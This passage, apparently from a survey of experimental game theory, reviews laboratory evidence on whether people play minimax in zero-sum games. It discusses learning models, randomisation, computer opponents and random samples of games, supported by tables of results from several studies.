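| 2 | Heads | Tails | 1, 0 | 73% | 1/2, 1/2 | 50% |
| 3 | Heads | Tails | 1, 0 | 73% | 1/3, 2/3 | 42% |
| 4 | Tails | Tails | 1, 1 | 50% | 1/4, 3/4 | 38% |
| 5 | Tails | Tails | 1, 2 | 27% | 1/5, 4/5 | 35% |

After round 3, the column player has shown tails twice in a row. The belief learner already favours tails, but the reinforcement learner does not, because a payoff of zero changes neither attraction. Two wins with tails then move the reinforcement learner further than the belief learner, because reinforcement adds up payoffs while beliefs average them.

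Reinforcement is another possible explanation for the own-payoff effect. A win worth 4 raises the attraction of heads four times as much as a win worth 1 would. Row players in Ochs's game would therefore lean towards heads as long as column players showed heads often enough to give them those wins.

The learning rules also require different information. Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*, point out that a reinforcement learner needs to see only their own payoffs and does not have to know the payoff table. A belief learner needs to know their own payoff for every combination of actions and what the opponent chose. An experimenter can therefore change which rules people can use without changing the equilibrium.

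### Why learners circle the equilibrium

When two players are learning in a constant-sum game, each adjusts to the other's changing play. In matching pennies, if the row player shows heads too often, the column player learns to show tails. The row player then moves towards tails to match, and the column player moves back towards heads to avoid matching.

The extreme case is a belief learner who remembers only the last round and always chooses the best reply to it. The row player then copies the column player's last choice, and the column player chooses the opposite of the row player's last choice. If both start with heads, the row player's choices are heads, heads, tails, tails, while the column player's are heads, tails, tails, heads, and both patterns then repeat. Like the fixed patterns described earlier, these choices match every average that minimax predicts and pass the runs test, although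 neither player randomises.

Longer memory smooths the circle but slows learning. Suppose an opponent shows heads in 60 of the first 100 rounds and in half of all rounds after that. If a player weights every round equally, the recorded average takes another 400 rounds to fall to 52 per cent. A player with φ = 0.9 adapts much faster, because the weights on all past rounds add up to the equivalent of about ten rounds. But this player also mistakes luck for a change of strategy. Against an opponent who tosses a fair coin, the player's estimate of the frequency of heads has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points around one half. Since the estimate changes gradually, the player will favour one side for several rounds and then the other, so the choices will be serially correlated even though the opponent is playing minimax.

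Okano cites proofs by Brown and Robinson in 1951 that when both players in a zero-sum game follow fictitious play, their choice frequencies converge to an equilibrium, so frequencies close to minimax are not evidence against learning. Selten and Chmura describe Nash equilibrium as a stationary state of reinforcement models like those of Erev and Roth, meaning that players who are at equilibrium have no systematic reason to move away from it. This does not show whether players reach equilibrium within 100 or 200 rounds.

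### Information in matching pennies

Mookherjee and Sopher (1994), in *Learning-Behavior in an Experimental Matching Pennies Game*, tested the effect of information about the opponent's past choices and payoffs. Two groups of ten pairs played repeated matching pennies, and only one group received this information.

The players without this information behaved like reinforcement learners, in that their past experience with each action affected what they chose next. The fully informed players' choices were much closer to independent draws from a fixed mixture.

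A player who knows the rules of matching pennies can work out the opponent's choice from the round's result, so hiding that choice matters only if the player has not seen the payoff table. The uninformed players were therefore in much the same position as the players in Suppes and Atkinson's experiments, and their departures from minimax provide little evidence about how informed people play.

The result for the informed players is more important because their choices looked independent, and most people do not produce independent choices without trying. Their frequencies alone would be weak evidence of minimax play, which in matching pennies is the same as tossing a coin. The informed players may have avoided patterns because they knew the opponent could see their record too. They may instead have been belief learners with long memories, who respond so weakly to each new round that their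 choices look independent. The experiment cannot show how close to independence their choices were, because each group had only ten pairs and the players in each pair influenced each other.

Azar and Bar-Eli count this experiment's informed group as support for equilibrium play, while Shachat and Swarthout (2008), in *How do people play against Nash opponents in games*, cite the experiment as evidence that play does not generally converge to equilibrium over time. The two readings are compatible, because players' choices could be close to independent from the start and never get any closer.

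The support for equilibrium did not extend to larger games. In *Learning and Decision Costs in Experimental Constant Sum Games* (1997), Mookherjee and Sopher used games with four or six actions for each player and varied the size of the payoffs. Play differed substantially from equilibrium, and a model in which players favour actions with higher average past payoffs explained it best. In a larger game, players have seen each action fewer times, and a single result can leave several possibilities for what the opponent will do next. Beliefs about the opponent are therefore harder to form, and players may find it easier to rely on their own past payoffs.

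### Support for minimax and its critics

The main experimental support for minimax in two-person zero-sum games comes from Binmore, Swierzbinski and Proulx (2001), in *Does Minimax Work?*. They saw no point in testing whether subjects could repeat von Neumann's reasoning. In their view, people who play minimax learn to do so by trial and error, so an experiment has to give them the chance to learn.

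Shachat and Swarthout group this experiment with O'Neill's because equilibrium describes play well enough qualitatively in both, even though a statistical test can reject its exact predictions. Okano, who focuses on exact predictions and individual players, lists the same experiment among those in which people typically did not play near minimax. These descriptions can both be true, as they were for O'Neill's players, who were much closer to minimax on average than many of them were individually.

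Binmore and colleagues argue that equilibrium predicts reasonably well in constant-sum games with two actions for each player. Selten and Chmura object that it is hard to judge how well equilibrium fits without comparing its fit with that of other theories.

Rosenthal, Shachat and Walker (2003), in *Hide and Seek in Arizona*, reached a less favourable verdict. Their players repeatedly played one of two versions of a zero-sum game of hide and seek. In the version that Shachat and Swarthout call Pursue-Evade, the row player is the pursuer and takes points from the column player, the evader, whenever their choices match:

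| | Evader: left | Evader: right |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuer: left | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Pursuer: right | 0, 0 | 2, −2 |

A match on the right is worth twice as much as a match on the left, so both players should choose left with probability 2/3, and the pursuer should gain 2/3 of a point per round on average. If the evader tosses a coin instead, the pursuer can average a full point per round by always going right.

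Rosenthal and colleagues found three departures from equilibrium that they considered puzzling. Behaviour differed between the two roles in a way the theory does not predict, and also between the two versions of the game. Players' choices also showed positive serial correlation, meaning that they repeated an action more often than chance would suggest. O'Neill's players, by contrast, had tended to switch too often.

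Learning could produce both the difference between roles and the repetition. In Pursue-Evade, the pursuer's better action depends on whether the evader chooses left more or less than two thirds of the time, and the reverse is true for the evader:

| Pursuer's share of left | Evader's share of left | Pursuer moves towards | Evader moves towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Below 2/3 | Right | Left |
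| Below 2/3 | Above 2/3 | Left | Left |
| Above 2/3 | Above 2/3 | Left | Right |
| Above 2/3 | Below 2/3 | Right | Right |

Players who start by choosing each side half the time begin in the first row of the table. The pursuer moves away from equilibrium, while the evader moves towards it and may pass it. They then go through the other rows in order and return to the first. If they learn slowly, the session may end before they complete a full cycle, and the evader will have chosen left more often than the pursuer. Each player will also have favoured one side for long stretches, which lowers the number of runs.

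Steady mistakes would also make the roles differ. In a logit equilibrium with a precision of 3, for example, the pursuer chooses left 57 per cent of the time and the evader 70 per cent. But quantal response players choose independently in every round, so this model cannot explain the positive serial correlation. Learning can explain it, and so can a reluctance to change actions. Shachat and Swarthout also had people play against a computer with a fixed mixture, and most of those who failed the runs test had too few runs, so the repetition does not depend on two learners responding to each other.

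Several differences in design may have contributed to the opposing conclusions. Informed players in matching pennies could easily find the minimax mixture, which is to choose each action half the time, whereas players in Pursue-Evade had to depart from equal proportions to reach equilibrium. The payoffs in Pursue-Evade also have three possible sizes, so attitudes to risk affect the prediction. If the pursuer's satisfaction grows with the square root of the points, the evader's equilibrium share of left falls from 67 to 59 per cent. Finally, the experimenters set different standards. Binmore and colleagues counted approximate agreement between averages and equilibrium as a success, but serial correlation is evidence against minimax however close the averages are.

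### Teams and individuals over 120 rounds

If players are learning to play minimax, they should be closer to it late in the session than early on. Okano reports that the experiments that tested this found no such tendency. Players typically departed from minimax in the early rounds and continued to do so until the end.

Okano looked for the trend among decision-makers who were more likely to show it. In O'Neill's game, teams of two had chosen cards at close to the minimax frequencies in both halves of the session. For the new experiment, Okano used a harder, five-action game that Rapoport and Boebel had designed in 1992. Under minimax play, both players choose the first action with probability 3/8, the second with 2/8 and each of the other three with 1/8.

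The 152 participants were students at Osaka University. They formed 28 pairs of two-person teams and 20 pairs of individuals, and each pair played 120 rounds together. Team members could discuss every decision face to face. The screen showed the payoff table and a history of both sides' choices, so all players had the information needed for either kind of learning.

Okano tested the two halves of the session separately. The table shows how many decision-makers failed the chi-square test of their choice frequencies at the 5 per cent level, for the two roles X and Y. The last row gives the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on all decision-makers of that type:

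| | Teams, rounds 1–60 | Teams, rounds 61–120 | Individuals, rounds 1–60 | Individuals, rounds 61–120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role X | 1 of 28 | 3 of 28 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Role Y | 4 of 28 | 5 of 28 | 4 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov p-value | 0.635 | 0.003 | 0.053 | 0.024 |

Teams' play was consistent with minimax in the first half of the session but not in the second, so Okano concludes that teams moved away from it over time. Individuals showed no clear movement toward or away from minimax.

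The evidence that play did not converge on minimax is stronger than the evidence that it moved further away. Both halves have 60 rounds, so a difference in length cannot explain the result. But the number of teams that failed rose only from 5 to 8 out of 56, which could easily be chance. Passing in one half and failing in the other also does not by itself show that a player's behaviour changed. Over all 120 rounds, 13 of the 56 teams and 9 of the 40 individuals failed. These numbers are higher than in either half, as expected if many players made the same error throughout and the longer record made it easier to detect, since errors in opposite directions would have cancelled out.

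Serial correlation was much weaker in Okano's data than in O'Neill's. Okano applied the runs test to each action separately, and no more than 5.4 per cent of teams and 10 per cent of individuals failed it for any action.

Okano also asked which model predicted each decision-maker's choices best. The candidates were minimax, quantal response equilibrium, reinforcement learning, belief learning and a hybrid called experience-weighted attraction. In the hybrid, players take account of what unused actions would have earned, but may give those payoffs less weight than the ones they received. A model with more adjustable parameters can nearly always fit a given record better, so Okano used the Akaike information criterion, −2 × log-likelihood + 2k, where k is the number of parameters. The model with the lowest score wins:

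| Best model over 120 rounds | Teams | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 51.8% | 50.0% |
| Belief learning | 26.8% | 2.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.7% | 7.5% |
| Experience-weighted attraction | 8.9% | 35.0% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 1.8% | 5.0% |

Minimax ranked first for half of the players, which is a good result for a model with no parameters to adjust. However, the criterion will often classify a player who learns a little as a minimax player, because the reinforcement model has two parameters and must raise the log-likelihood by more than 2 to rank above minimax. Under a stricter criterion, which Okano also used, the required increase is about 4.8 over 120 rounds, and minimax then ranks first for 77 per cent of teams and 80 per cent of individuals.

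For the teams as a group, belief learning fitted choices best in the first half, when their choice frequencies passed most of the tests, and minimax fitted best in the second half, when the frequencies failed. These results are compatible because belief learners can have the right frequencies on average while reacting to the opponent from round to round, and a fixed mixture can be measurably wrong and still predict better than the alternatives.

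### Are the sessions too short?

Okano offers two possible explanations for why play does not move towards minimax. People may need more repetitions than experimenters give them, or they may be unable to learn minimax play at all.

The first explanation has a good argument behind it. In matching pennies, if the opponent shows heads 55 per cent of the time, one side of the coin wins ten percentage points more often than the other. But the opponent's excess of heads will not reach two standard deviations until about round 400. A player in a session of 100 or 200 rounds cannot reliably notice the error, so the opponent has little reason to correct it. Players therefore can't reasonably be expected to achieve the last ten percentage points of learning in such a session.

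A supporter of minimax can use this defence to excuse any failure, because however long the session was, they can say that convergence would have come later. They could say that even the 500-round sessions run by Erev and colleagues, in which the joint frequencies still led to rejection of minimax in every game, were too short.

However, an experiment can detect players approaching minimax even if they do not reach it. Suppose 40 players have a target of 0.4, and their own probabilities vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the first half of a 105-round session and 0.05 in the second. Comparing the spread of their observed frequencies in the two halves would detect the improvement about 70 per cent of the time. The defence is therefore reasonable if it includes a prediction that play will be closer to minimax in later rounds than in earlier ones. Current evidence gives little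 support to that prediction. Learning may occur too slowly to detect in 100 rounds, but it would then explain little of what people do in those rounds.

Researchers can also test learning in a short session by using games in which it does not lead to equilibrium. Cason and colleagues used two versions of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action, called Dumb, that is not the best reply to any single action. Both games have the same Nash equilibrium, in which players choose Dumb half the time. Under fictitious play with greater weight on recent rounds, players approach this equilibrium in one game, but in the other they enter a cycle in which they stop choosing Dumb.

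Each game had a low-pay and a high-pay version, with cash rewards two and a half times larger in the high-pay version. Players chose Dumb least often, and were furthest from equilibrium, in the unstable game with high pay. Learning theory predicts this pattern, while quantal response equilibrium predicts that higher pay will bring play closer to equilibrium in both games. Players still chose Dumb far more often than learning theory without noise predicts, so the experiment supports the predicted direction of the effect better than its predicted size.

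The same design would not work for a constant-sum game, because fictitious play leads to equilibrium frequencies there. An experimenter can still change how quickly people learn without changing the equilibrium, as Mookherjee and Sopher did by giving one group information about the opponent. If people depart from minimax because they have not learned enough, better information should bring them closer to it within a session of the same length. The informed players were closer to independent choice, which is the best support from matching pennies for the view that lack of learning explains the departures.

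## Elicited mixtures and computer opponents

Slow learning is one reason people may not play minimax, and another is that they may be unable to randomise. Suppose a player in O'Neill's card game shows the Joker in a third of all rounds and switches too often. The player may have wanted a mixture other than 40 per cent Jokers, or may have wanted that mixture and carried it out badly. An experimenter cannot tell which from the choices alone. Some experimenters have therefore done the randomising for the players, and others have replaced the human opponent with a computer whose strategy they control.

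### Imitating a coin

People who try to produce a random sequence usually switch too often. One explanation is that they remember their last few choices and pick the next one to keep heads and tails balanced. Someone who remembers only two choices, both heads, will choose tails. A longer memory weakens this habit but does not remove it.

Psychologists have estimated that people imitating a coin choose heads about 42 per cent of the time after one head, 32 per cent after two in a row and 21 per cent after three. If the same holds for tails, 3 per cent of choices are followed by three more of the same, compared with 12.5 per cent for a real coin. An opponent who predicted a switch after three identical choices would be right 79 per cent of the time.

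Rapoport and Budescu found in 1992 that people produced more random sequences when playing against an opponent than when trying to imitate a coin. Budescu and Rapoport (1994), in *Subjective randomization in one‐and two‐person games*, compared the two situations in two further experiments. Playing an opponent might help because predictable players lose money, which gives them a motive to avoid patterns. It might also help by distracting players from their own past choices, which makes those choices harder to balance.

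Poor randomising cannot explain all the departures from minimax. Switching too often makes players' totals vary less than they would by chance, but the Joker counts of O'Neill's players varied about twice as much as they would by chance. Many of these players must therefore have been using different mixtures.

### Filling a box with cards

Shachat used O'Neill's game to observe directly how players intended to mix their actions. Each action had its own colour, and in every round the players filled a box with 100 cards in any combination of the four colours. A random draw from the box then determined the action. A minimax player would put in 40 cards for the Joker and 20 for each number card. Because the draw does the randomising, a habit of switching cannot distort the result. The experimenter also sees the whole mixture in every round rather than estimating it from a long series of choices.

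Shachat concluded that the players' intended behaviour was not minimax. *A hidden Markov model for the detection of pure and mixed strategy* (Shachat, Swarthout and Wei, 2014) describes the patterns in this and similar experiments. Some people almost always chose a pure strategy, which in Shachat's game meant filling the box with one colour. Others almost always chose a mixture, and a third group used both, usually for long stretches at a time. Many of the mixtures gave equal weight to some or all of the actions.

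A good opponent can exploit equal weights. If the column player puts in 25 cards of each colour, the row player can win half of all rounds by always playing a number card, rather than the 40 per cent that minimax allows. Ochs's players divided ten plays between the two sides in each round, so their tendency to favour the larger prize was not a failure to randomise either.

Shachat and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the method. A player may randomise mentally and then fill the box with the chosen colour, so a series of one-colour boxes could come from a mixed strategy. The unusual procedure may also encourage people to use mixtures they would not otherwise consider. However, neither weakness explains why someone who wanted the minimax mixture would put in equal numbers of each colour.

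### Playing against the equilibrium mixture

When two people fail to reach equilibrium, each may be responding sensibly to the other's mistakes. Shachat and Swarthout ruled this out by fixing one side's strategy. They had 60 undergraduates, at the University of Arizona and an IBM research centre, play 200 rounds of a two-by-two game. The students played each other for the first 23 rounds, and from round 24 each faced a computer that chose at random with the equilibrium probabilities.

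The experimenters did not tell the students about the change. They also kept the original pace of play by having the computers reveal their choices only after both students in a pair had chosen.

Half the students played Pursue-Evade, the zero-sum game from *Hide and Seek in Arizona* in which both players should choose left with probability 2/3. The other half played a game called Gamble-Safe, with these payoffs:

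| | Column: left (gamble) | Column: right (safe) |
|---|---|---|
| Row: left (gamble) | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row: right (safe) | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the only Nash equilibrium of Gamble-Safe, both players choose left half the time and earn 1 on average. But either player can earn 1 for certain by choosing right, which is the minimax strategy. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that equilibrium is implausible in games like this because it involves unnecessary risk. If the column player always chooses right, for example, the row player's equilibrium mixture earns only 0.5. Because the minimax and equilibrium strategies differ, Gamble-Safe tests only Nash equilibrium.

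Shachat and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 110 students at Xiamen University in China. The students played all 200 rounds against the computer and knew this, but did not know how it chose its moves. The table shows how many students' choices in the last 100 rounds failed a test of each mixture at the 5 per cent level. In Gamble-Safe the two mixtures are the same.

| Game and role | First experiment: equilibrium rejected | First experiment: equal mixing rejected | Xiamen: equilibrium rejected | Xiamen: equal mixing rejected |
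|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue-Evade, pursuer | 6 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 12 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
| Pursue-Evade, evader | 14 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 20 of 27 | 15 of 27 |
| Gamble-Safe, row | 11 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 15 of 28 | 15 of 28 |
| Gamble-Safe, column | 10 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 21 of 28 | 21 of 28 |

The tests rejected equilibrium play for 41 of the 60 students in the first experiment (68 per cent) and 68 of the 110 in Xiamen (62 per cent). Knowing that the opponent was a computer apparently made little difference, although the two groups of students also differed in other ways. In Pursue-Evade, the tests also rejected equal mixing for half of the students in the first experiment and almost two thirds of those in Xiamen.

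Pursuers seem to have come closer to equilibrium than evaders. They chose left 59 per cent of the time in the last 100 rounds of the first experiment and 63 per cent over the whole session in Xiamen. Evaders chose left 41 and 51 per cent of the time. But passing the test is only weak evidence of equilibrium play. A student who tossed a coin would fail about 93 per cent of the time, but one who chose left with probability 0.6 would fail only about 30 per cent of the time.

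### The indifference problem

Shachat and Swarthout describe their experiment as a test of whether a mixed equilibrium is self-enforcing, meaning that people will adopt their part of it when the opponent already plays the other part. There is a good theoretical reason to expect that they will not. For a pursuer in Pursue-Evade, the argument runs as follows:

1. The computer chooses left with probability 2/3 in every round, whatever has happened before.
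2. Left therefore earns the pursuer 1 point in two thirds of rounds, and right earns 2 points in one third of rounds. Both average 2/3 of a point.
3. It follows that every mixture and every pattern of choices earns the same average, including choosing right in all 177 rounds against the computer.
4. A player who cares only about average earnings therefore gains nothing by moving towards minimax and loses nothing by moving away.

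The same argument applies to every mixed equilibrium, because each player's mixture makes the other indifferent. A departure from minimax in this experiment therefore does not lower a student's expected payoff, and the 41 rejections do not show that the students failed to respond to incentives.

Minimax still has one advantage, which is protection against an opponent who might notice a pattern. Students in the first experiment had reason to want this protection, since they had started against a human and did not know that their opponent had changed. Most of them departed from equilibrium anyway, so any concern about exploitation was not enough to keep them there. Equilibrium and minimax coincide in Pursue-Evade, so departures in that game are evidence against the idea that people choose minimax out of caution.

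The second premise holds only for average earnings. Left and right earn the pursuer the same on average, but left wins twice as often. Pursuers who disliked risk, or simply enjoyed winning, would favour left and could end up near the equilibrium frequency without strategic reasoning. For evaders, right avoids a loss in two thirds of rounds and left in one third. Evaders in the first experiment chose right 59 per cent of the time, so players in both roles favoured the action that succeeded more often. Evaders in Xiamen chose the two actions about equally, which makes this explanation less convincing.

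Luck can also make one action earn more than the other for a while. If a pursuer divides 100 rounds equally between left and right, the difference between the average points earned from the two actions has a standard deviation of 0.15. As in matching pennies, a player who learns from results will therefore often favour one action for a stretch. This may be why 22 of the 60 students in the first experiment failed the runs test with too few runs, and only four with too many.

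### Classifying play as pure or mixed

In *Man versus Nash* (2011), Shachat, Swarthout and Wei analysed the first experiment using a model that allows players to change strategy, which the frequency tests do not. Their 2014 paper applied the same model to the Xiamen data.

In this hidden Markov model, each state is a strategy, and a player is in one state in each round. Pursue-Evade has four states: always right, equal mixing, the equilibrium mixture, and always left. Gamble-Safe has three, because equal mixing is the equilibrium. The states are hidden because the experimenter sees only the choices. The model is Markov because the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. Researchers estimate what share of players start in each state and how likely players are to move from one state to another.

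Streaks provide much of the information about which state a player is in. A player in the "always left" state is certain to choose left ten times in a row, but the probability is only 0.017 under the equilibrium mixture and 0.001 under equal mixing. If the four states were equally likely initially and the player did not change state, the probability of "always left" after ten lefts would be 98 per cent. If the player then chose right even once, they could no longer be in that state.

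A 200-round session has 4²⁰⁰ possible sequences of states, too many to check one by one, so the researchers used a sampling method. A computer draws a plausible sequence of states for each player, estimates the model's probabilities from those sequences, draws new sequences using the new estimates, and repeats this thousands of times.

The estimates give the long-run share of players in each state, assuming that the probabilities of moving between states stay the same. For Pursue-Evade they are:

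| State | Pursuers, first experiment | Evaders, first experiment | Pursuers, Xiamen | Evaders, Xiamen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 13% | 23% | 5% | 18% |
| Equal mixing | 41% | 54% | 27% | 39% |
| Equilibrium mixture | 32% | 10% | 55% | 36% |
| Always left | 15% | 13% | 13% | 8% |

Equal mixing attracted more players than equilibrium in three of the four groups. In Xiamen, the share of pursuers in the equilibrium state rose from an estimated 19 per cent at the start to 55 per cent in the long run, while the share of evaders fell from 74 to 36 per cent. Shachat and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium is only partially self-enforcing.

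These labels are less precise than they look. A player must make about 36 choices before the gap between frequencies of 1/2 and 2/3 reaches two standard deviations, but pursuers in Xiamen stayed in the equilibrium state for only about 16 rounds at a time. The model can therefore estimate shares for the whole group better than it can label one player's stretch of play. When the researchers let the data determine each state's mixture, pursuers in the state nearest to equilibrium played left with a probability close to 3/4, and evaders in the "always right" state played left about 15 per cent of the time.

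The model also cannot reliably distinguish a deliberate pure strategy from poor randomising. If a player tries to mix but repeats choices too often, the model may classify the resulting streaks as pure play.

For column players in Gamble-Safe in Xiamen, the estimated probability of moving from "always left" to "always right" was 79 per cent per round, so a stay in "always left" lasted only 1.2 rounds on average. The probability of the reverse move was 10 per cent. The researchers describe this as cycling between pure strategies, but a player who chose left at random in about one round in eight would produce almost the same record.

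For the Gamble-Safe column players, predictions of new choices support the simpler description, in which each player keeps a fixed mixture. The researchers fitted several models to the first 100 rounds and used them to predict each choice in the last 100. Setting each player's mixture equal to their earlier frequency produced a log-likelihood of −1,429. The hidden Markov model did worse, at −1,517 with preset states and −1,436 with estimated mixtures.

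In Pursue-Evade, the hidden Markov models predicted at least about as well as fixed individual mixtures, but the gains were small. For evaders, the equilibrium mixture assigned a typical probability of 47 per cent to the choices they made, below the 50 per cent that a coin toss would give. Fixed individual mixtures raised this to 51.8 per cent, and the best hidden Markov model to 51.9 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from allowing for differences between people, and very little from tracking changes in their strategies.

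### Opponents that exploit mistakes

A computer that responds to the player's mistakes can restore the reward for playing minimax. In *Cognitive load and mixed strategies*, Duffy, Naddeo and colleagues (2016) used two such programs and two that players could exploit. In their game, the player earns 1 point for choosing up when the computer chooses down, 2 points for choosing down when the computer chooses up, and nothing when the choices match. Choosing up with probability 2/3 guarantees the player an average of 2/3 of a point.

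One of the exploiting programs played minimax for five rounds. After that, it chose the best reply to the player's last four choices half the time and played minimax otherwise. The other targeted the common habit of repeating an action after a win and changing it after a loss. Of the two exploitable programs, one chose up and down with equal probability and the other repeated the pattern up, down, down.

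Against the first program, large mistakes reduce a player's earnings substantially, but small ones hardly matter. A player who always chose down would earn only 1/3 of a point per round once the program began to respond, half the minimax guarantee. A player who chose down at random 55 per cent of the time, close to the average in the experiment, would earn about 0.64. Over a 50-round block, this player would lose little more than one point relative to the guarantee, while luck alone gives total earnings a standard deviation of nearly six points. Most players therefore could not have learned from their earnings that they were choosing down too often, even against an opponent designed to exploit mistakes.

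Players earned 0.72 points per round against the program designed to exploit the win-repeat habit, significantly more than the 0.67 that minimax guarantees. A program that departs from minimax to exploit a habit can lose points if its opponents do not have that habit.

Players also missed much of what they could have earned from the exploitable programs. Against equal mixing, always choosing down would have earned 1 point per round, but players averaged 0.79, not much more than the 0.75 expected from tossing a coin. Against the repeating pattern, they also averaged 0.79, when they could have earned 1.33 by working out the pattern. Shachat and Swarthout had found in an earlier experiment that people generally do exploit computers with fixed mixtures that are far enough from equilibrium. According to Duffy and colleagues, equal mixing was close to the point at which players in that experiment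 began to notice the computer's mistake, and those players had 200 rounds to notice it, compared with 50 here.

### Memory load

The experiment mainly tested whether people mix badly because mixing takes too much mental effort. The 130 students, from Rutgers University-Camden and Haverford College, played 50 rounds while remembering a one-digit number and 50 while remembering a six-digit number. They received a new number before each round and had to report it afterwards. Each student faced one exploitable and one exploiting program. Every memory error reduced the number of rounds they were paid for, so they had a strong reason to remember the numbers. They recalled 98 per cent of the one-digit numbers and 88 per cent of the six-digit ones.

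The heavier load had little effect on how the students mixed. Against the exploiting programs, they chose down 54 per cent of the time with six digits and 56 per cent with one, when minimax required 33 per cent. The tests rejected the minimax frequencies under both loads. In their 2016 draft, Duffy and colleagues also report that students switched actions in 49.5 per cent of rounds with six digits and 48 per cent with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The similar switching rates are some evidence against the idea that an opponent improves randomising by distracting the player.

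Earnings depended on the program:

| Computer's strategy | Points per round, one digit | Points per round, six digits |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mixing | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Repeated pattern | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Exploits the win-repeat habit | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Exploits the last four choices | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Overall averages were almost identical, at 0.73 and 0.74. After allowing for differences between programs, Duffy and colleagues estimated that students earned 0.03 points more per round when they had six digits to remember instead of one. The advantage came from the first 25 rounds of each block, after which only the students with one digit improved. Duffy and colleagues suggest that students with more attention to spare learned more but spent too many early rounds experimenting.

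This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Students with the heavier memory load earned more against only two of the four programs. The largest difference was against the repeated pattern, which only 22 students played against while remembering six digits. A few people who spotted the pattern could account for much of that difference.

The finding that load did not affect mixing may also be weak evidence about mental effort, because the students seem to have made little effort in either condition. They made about 95 per cent of their choices within three seconds, and the software recorded more than a quarter as taking zero seconds. They may have done some of their thinking while looking at the previous result, but they had to remember the number then too. Duffy and colleagues reached the same conclusions in the version they published in 2024.

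Geng, Peng, Shachat and Zhong (2015) had adolescents play against each other and compared their play with their scores on tests of mathematics and abstract reasoning. Those with higher scores did not mix better, choose more independently or earn more.

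## Samples of ten and twelve games

Most experiments on minimax use one or two games that the experimenter picked, so the result may depend on which games were chosen. For example, people who ignore the payoffs and toss a coin are playing minimax in matching pennies but not in Pursue-Evade. To address this problem, two studies each tested ten or more games under the same procedure.

### Ten games drawn at random

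Erev and colleagues generated their ten games at random. For each game, they drew four numbers between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01, and used them as the row player's chances of winning in the four cells. They discarded any game in which either player had one action that was at least as good as the other whatever the opponent did, and kept the first ten games that required mixing. About one draw in three produces such a game, because the two largest numbers must lie on the same diagonal of the table.

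The 360 players, at Harvard, the University of Pittsburgh and the Technion in Israel, formed 180 fixed pairs. Each pair played one game for 500 rounds, for three or four cents per win. In half the pairs, players knew the four winning chances and saw their opponent's choice after every round. In the other half, players knew only that such chances existed and never saw their opponent's choice.

For each game and information condition, the experimenters ran the chi-square test of joint frequencies on the first 100 rounds, the last 100 and all 500. All 60 pooled tests rejected minimax. Separate tests of each pair rejected it for all 90 informed pairs and 84 of the 90 uninformed pairs.

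The pooled rejections are unsurprising, since each test covered between 900 and 4,500 rounds. The results for single pairs are more informative, because all 90 informed pairs failed even over blocks of 100 rounds. In the game with minimax probabilities of 0.606 and 0.454, two people tossing coins would fail the test over 100 rounds only about half the time. All nine informed pairs who played it failed, so they were probably further from minimax than coin-tossers would be. They may also have chosen in streaks, which makes rejection more likely because the test assumes independent rounds.

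In the most lopsided game, minimax requires the row player to choose the first action 98.5 per cent of the time and the column player 20.6 per cent. Over the first 100 rounds, informed players chose it 79.8 and 63.3 per cent of the time. The joint frequencies were even further from the prediction:

| Outcome | Predicted | Observed, rounds 1–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the first action | 20.3% | 52.0% |
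| Row first, column second | 78.2% | 27.8% |
| Row second, column first | 0.3% | 11.3% |
| Both choose the second action | 1.2% | 8.9% |

The outcome that should have ended more than three quarters of the rounds ended little more than a quarter of them.

### Distance from equal mixing

Erev and colleagues compared the games using the distance measure described earlier, the square root of the sum of the squared differences for the two roles. For each game, they measured the distance from minimax to equal mixing, in which both players choose each action half the time, and the distance from minimax to the players' average choice frequencies. They then fitted a straight line to these two distances across the ten games.

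Play was further from minimax in games where minimax was further from equal mixing. Over all 500 rounds, the fitted line relating the two distances had a slope of 0.85, with a standard error of 0.09, so when minimax was 0.10 further from equal mixing, play was about 0.085 further from minimax. Ranking the informed games by either distance gave almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The relationship also held in the first 100 rounds and the last 100. In 13 games from earlier experiments with varying procedures, the slope was 0.55.

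If everyone played minimax, the distance between play and minimax would be zero in every game, apart from chance, and the slope would be zero. If everyone tossed a coin in every round, play would be at equal mixing, so its distance from minimax would match that of equal mixing in each game, and the slope would be 1. The estimated slope of 0.85 is much closer to 1 than to zero, and is not statistically distinguishable from 1.

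Minimax's apparent success in games where it predicts nearly equal mixing is weak evidence for it, since players tossing a coin would fit the prediction about as well. Only games where it predicts clearly unequal mixing can support it, and it predicted play poorly in those games. Earlier experiments may therefore disagree partly because they used different games. O'Neill's card game is an exception, because average play was much closer to minimax than to choosing each card equally often.

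A slope near 1 does not show that players mixed equally, because the distance measure ignores direction. Their play can be as far from minimax as equal mixing is without being close to equal mixing. In the first 100 rounds of the most lopsided game, for example, play was 0.47 from minimax and 0.33 from equal mixing.

Slow learning could explain the direction of play in that game. If both players start at equal mixing, one learns to move towards minimax while the other moves away from it until the first has arrived, as with the evader and pursuer in Pursue-Evade. The row players' 79.8 per cent lies between one half and their target of 98.5 per cent, while the column players' 63.3 per cent is on the opposite side of one half from their target. Because the row players' target is so far from one half, the column players' error can last. If learning is the explanation, it was too slow to remove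 the pattern within 500 rounds.

The slope did not differ significantly between informed and uninformed players. Uninformed players could not have calculated minimax, so the similarity is evidence against the idea that informed players got close to it by reasoning about the payoffs. However, with only ten games in each condition, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

### Twelve games and five theories

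In the ten-game study, the only alternative to minimax was equal mixing. Selten and Chmura compared Nash equilibrium with four other theories that also predict a fixed frequency for each action. They used six constant-sum games and six non-constant-sum games, chosen to cover a wide range of equilibria. They made each non-constant-sum game from one of the constant-sum games by adding a constant to some of the payoffs without changing any best reply, so the two games in each pair have the same Nash equilibrium.

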